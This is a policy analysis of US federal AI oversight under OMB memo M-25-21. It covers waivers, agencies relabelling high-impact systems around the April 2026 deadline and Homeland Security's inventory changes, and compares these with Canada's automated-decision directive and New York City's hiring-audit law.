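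Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He complained that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review waivers, that neither Congress nor the public is notified of them, and that they never expire. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center objected that any competent officer could put together a justification.

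The directive does require a waiver to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". This limits waivers of the seven practices, because M-25-21 is government-wide policy. If the officer wants to skip testing for a high-impact system, OMB's two grounds for a waiver should still apply, as should its yearly certification and public summary. The limit is weaker for the surveillance ban, which is the department's own rule, because OMB's procedure covers waivers of OMB's requirements. Bowman's complaints are therefore strongest where the department's rules go beyond OMB's.

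An ICE spokesperson replied that the agency would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. This assurance is limited, because a use with a waiver would also be consistent with the directive.

There is a case for allowing exceptions, because the department deals with hurricanes, cyberattacks and border emergencies, and no one drafting a directive can foresee all of them. Officials may also be tempted to quietly ignore a rule without exceptions, whereas a formal waiver at least leaves a record with someone's name on it. A department that can make exceptions may also be more willing to adopt strict rules.

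These arguments are strong for procedural rules, such as a paperwork deadline during a hurricane, but much weaker for the surveillance ban. As Wilkinson describes it, the ban covers only improper surveillance, and it is hard to think of a good reason for that. If the department still wants an emergency exception, it could let the officer suspend a prohibition for 30 days, but require the privacy office's agreement for any extension and a public notice afterwards.

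### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to implement and document the seven practices for their high-impact uses. They had to safely stop any use that didn't comply. FedScoop reporters approached 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and read the inventories that some of them had updated.

| Agency | Compliance | Changes to its list |
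|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said all practices were in place | Paused or ended uses that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review and monitoring still in development | Removed uses that didn't meet requirements |
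| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses, with no information on appeals | Retired a third, which had been a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | Didn't comment | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services were among those that neither replied nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security alone had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, so the public had no new information about more than a third of the systems the deadline covered. One of these systems was Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents photograph someone and check their identity against a database.

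A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

The result at Veterans Affairs is the most encouraging. Its 90 deployed uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed tumour could be fatal. The four rollbacks are what should happen under the rule when a system isn't ready. However, FedScoop could read only what the department had entered. Readers can't tell from an entry listing an independent review whether the review took two hours or two weeks, and moving a tool to "pre-deployment" protects patients only if doctors have stopped using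 it.

NASA's spokesperson said the guardrails were in place, but the agency's own inventory listed two of them as incomplete. If the system was already in ordinary use, M-25-21 required NASA to stop using it until both were complete.

#### Relabelling

An agency facing the deadline could do the required work, stop using the system, or decide that the system had never been high-impact. The Department of Energy took the third option for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, two commercial AI products used at its Oak Ridge laboratory.

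That decision may well be correct. People mostly use such assistants to draft and summarise text, and it was perhaps odd to call them high-impact. The timing justifies a closer look but doesn't prove the decision wrong, because a deadline also prompts people to check their old entries. To tell whether the change was a correction or an evasion, an outsider would need to know what staff use the assistants for and whether any of those uses affects somebody's job, benefits or safety.

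#### One waiver, for a system that didn't need it

FedScoop described only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department labelled the tool not high-impact, so M-25-21 didn't require that review.

Waivers have been rare so far, though Anex-Ries expects them to become more common. Their rarity probably doesn't mean that agencies found the seven practices easy, since relabelling a system takes less paperwork than getting a waiver. A count of how often agencies avoid the safeguards should therefore include relabelled systems and long-running pilots as well as waivers.

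### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It had also changed the status of several systems, often without explanation.

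ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses number plates from deployment back to a pilot. It then deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from those safeguards but are supposed to be limited in duration, and this one had been operating since September 2025, which is a long time for a pilot. Drivers presumably can't opt out either, although OMB asks for an opt-out only "when possible". Unless ICE has also reduced the tool's scale and set an end date, the new label changes only the paperwork.

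Customs and Border Protection changed the status of a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Bowman found this perhaps the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence. The department did give a reason that readers can assess when it downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud. It said that officers use the database as an advanced search tool and that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision.

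In one change that went the other way, the Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, but considered an appeals process "not applicable". Bowman thought a mistake by the tool could stop someone from travelling or even lead to their detention, in which case an appeal would matter a great deal.

The inventory also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been live since June 2025, about a year before the public list recorded it as deployed. During that year, an applicant whose words the tool mistranslated would have had little chance of learning that the government considered it high-impact.

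Outside critics are harsher. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE fall short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that the department avoids the high-impact label by pointing out that a human reviews the AI's output, reasoning it calls a fallacy. As with the personnel agency's memo on hiring, whether that reasoning holds depends on whether officers really examine the underlying evidence.

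Agencies could easily make changes to a system's status less suspicious by keeping the old entry visible, with the date of the change and a one-sentence reason. This would also protect officials who have good reasons for downgrading a system but currently look just like those who don't.

### Did compliance get worse after 2024?

Compliance appears to have fallen sharply, judging by the headline figures. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported that by 16 December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for over 80% of the uses that affected rights or safety, and independent evaluations for over 70% (Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*). Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

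These figures measure different things. Martorana counted how many uses had one particular document, while Brookings counted how many were missing at least one of several. If an agency had to fill in nine fields and completed each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others, the share of systems with all nine would be:

*0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13, or 13%*

About 87% would then lack something, even though agencies had done four fifths of the work. Both headlines could have appeared even if compliance had not changed between the two years.

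The figures also come from different dates and different lists. Agencies began publishing the 2025 inventory in January 2026, more than two months before they had to comply, so the 85% mainly reflects how much work they had left. Martorana's figures, collected under the 2024 rules, date from mid-December 2024, when OMB had already given some agencies extra time. They cover roughly 220 systems, about 13% of just over 1,700 uses. Brookings later counted 351 such systems in the full 2024 inventory, and the 80% may not hold for the others.

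In 2024, only about half of the AI uses affecting people's rights had a process for appealing or opting out.

In April 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summed up its review of the first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure. It also warned that inconsistent reporting and unclear risk labels make it hard to judge the real effects of federal AI. That caution applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic readings of the inventories. The organisation campaigns for stronger safeguards, and two of its analysts supply much of the criticism in FedScoop's articles, so that criticism doesn't independently confirm the review. However, anyone can check that the entries they describe as missing are absent.

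Compliance was also poor before the current policy. According to Stanford HAI (2025), a research institute at Stanford University, assessments of the government's first AI directives found weak and inconsistent implementation. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI policies. The true figure could be higher, because agencies may have done work that they never published.

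All of these numbers depend on what agencies report about themselves. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, once checked the two cybersecurity entries in Homeland Security's inventory and found that one wasn't AI. The department hadn't been verifying its entries. Since an agency can be wrong about whether a system is AI, its answer on whether the system has an "appropriate fail-safe" also needs checking.

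### Canada's missing assessments

Canada has required departments to publish impact assessments since 2019, but few appeared at first. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five. They were policy staff but were not writing for the government. They suggested innocent explanations: the directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought after 1 April 2020, the pandemic had pulled staff away, and some departments may not have heard of the rule. They expected the number to rise.

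The number published rose slowly. Departments had published only 18 by 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with over 400 entries from more than 40 institutions (Das, Tessono and colleagues, *Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026). Dividing 18 by 400 gives a figure below 5%, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and cover different things. The register lists AI of all kinds, while the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, including some that aren't AI. The gap is still big enough to justify asking each department which of its registered systems the directive covers, and nobody can calculate a compliance rate until the departments answer.

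Departments also faced little risk of punishment for ignoring the rule. The government can respond to a breach with anything from training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues noted that the Treasury Board Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action over the directive.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool gets an independent bias audit every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

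*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Employers without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover how they use them. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

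Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules limit to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or can override conclusions based on other factors. An employer who gives an AI score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can therefore skip the audit, provided the score never overrides the interview. Under OMB's wording, that score could still be "a principal basis" for the decision, so the city's test is even easier to avoid than the federal one.

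Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

A state audit provides better evidence of compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one possible problem, while the state auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), a page from a company called Bias Audit USA.

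OMB could learn from this with little extra work, because M-25-21 already requires agencies to be ready to show how they have implemented the practices. It could pick 30 high-impact uses at random and ask for the impact assessments and reviewers' comments. If a fifth of all the assessments were missing or empty, a sample of 30 would probably include about six of them, and almost certainly at least one. Agencies would also have a reason to write their files properly if they knew that any of them might be in next year's sample.

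### Whether gates reduce harm

Even perfect compliance wouldn't prove that people are better off. The benefits agency could complete all seven practices on time and still stop payments to 700 honest claimants, while an agency with half its forms missing might have a better model and stop payments to 200.

The inventories, audits and studies above count documents. None compares outcomes for people under systems that passed through an approval gate with outcomes under similar systems that didn't, so they can't show whether gates prevent much harm or whether the same safeguards would have appeared without them.

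A simple comparison of the harm caused by high-impact and ordinary systems would be misleading. High-impact systems get more scrutiny because they are more dangerous, so they would probably cause more harm even if the scrutiny worked well, just as people in hospital are sicker than people at home.

Canada's scoring system offers a fairer test. It requires a final human decision for a system that scores 51% but not for one that scores 50%, although the two are probably about equally risky. Researchers could compare complaints and overturned decisions for systems just above and just below this cutoff. They would need far more than 18 published assessments, though, and would have to exclude departments that had adjusted their answers to stay below it.

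An agency can get weaker but quicker evidence by recording what each review changed. Suppose the benefits agency had planned to use one caseworker per file until a reviewer objected, and adding a second cut the expected number of wrongly stopped payments from 700 a year to 360. The agency could credit the review with that reduction of 340 if it wouldn't otherwise have added the second caseworker. If an agency found that none of 50 reviews had changed anything, either its systems were unusually good or its reviews were ineffective. It could find out which by having an outsider repeat five of the reviews.

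### What gates cost

People who want lighter approval requirements also lack good data. Their argument is plausible, because reviews take staff time and delay any benefits from the system. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained at a conference that acquisition and security processes often take so long that agencies end up with outdated technology (FedScoop). That is a serious problem when AI models improve within months. However, he was talking about buying and securing software in general, not about impact assessments.

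Agencies mostly cite obstacles to using AI other than review. Their 2025 compliance plans named poor data, old IT systems, a shortage of skilled staff and tight resources (FedScoop). Brookings, which also interviewed technologists at eight agencies, pointed to limited staff capacity, procurement and funding problems, low public trust and a risk-averse culture. According to Brookings, agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available. A three-month review is short by comparison, but it adds to the wait if nobody starts it until the money arrives.

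Approval gates might do hidden damage in a risk-averse culture. Brookings found that even talented technologists may choose conventional approaches when they aren't sure their leaders will support an experiment. Requiring another signed form could make them more cautious. But it could also encourage them to experiment, because several technologists said that explicit permission from a supervisor had helped them succeed, and a signed approval is one kind of explicit permission.

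Approval requirements haven't stopped federal agencies from adopting AI. The number of uses they reported rose by nearly 70% in 2025, though better reporting explains part of that increase. No one knows how much faster agencies would have adopted AI with fewer rules.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had avoided automated hiring tools altogether because of the city's law, even though the city hadn't brought any enforcement actions. The law did some harm if those tools would have found good candidates whom recruiters miss, but if they would have rejected people unfairly, it worked without being enforced.

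The same uncertainty applies to the systems that Homeland Security retired by July 2026. One was a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. Another was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. FedScoop reports no official reason for retiring either. If the Coast Guard tool was retired because of paperwork, people could drown as a result. If a review found that the absconding score didn't work, the approval process protected people from a bad system, but only after seven years of use. If the department had published a one-sentence reason for each retirement, the public would know why it happened.

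Some officials want to change the incentives rather than the rules. Acquisition guidance from the Department of the Interior (2026) suggests using recognition and bonuses to reward "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds things up. It also recommends that buyers rely on approvals security and AI officials have already given rather than repeat the work.

Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible as long as the earlier approval covers the same use. The bonuses for early approval are a worse idea, because a director who earned one for approving the benefits model a month early would gain from a risk that falls entirely on claimants, and would earn nothing for refusing the model. An agency that wants to reward good judgement should wait a year, check how the approved systems performed, and reward justified refusals too.

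The same guidance proposes measuring how long acquisitions take compared with older methods. Agencies could do the same for approvals by recording when each system's team asked for approval, when the reviewer finished and when the official signed. If they also recorded what the review changed and how many people the system later harmed, they could see whether, for example, a two-month review had prevented 340 wrongly stopped payments or only added paperwork.
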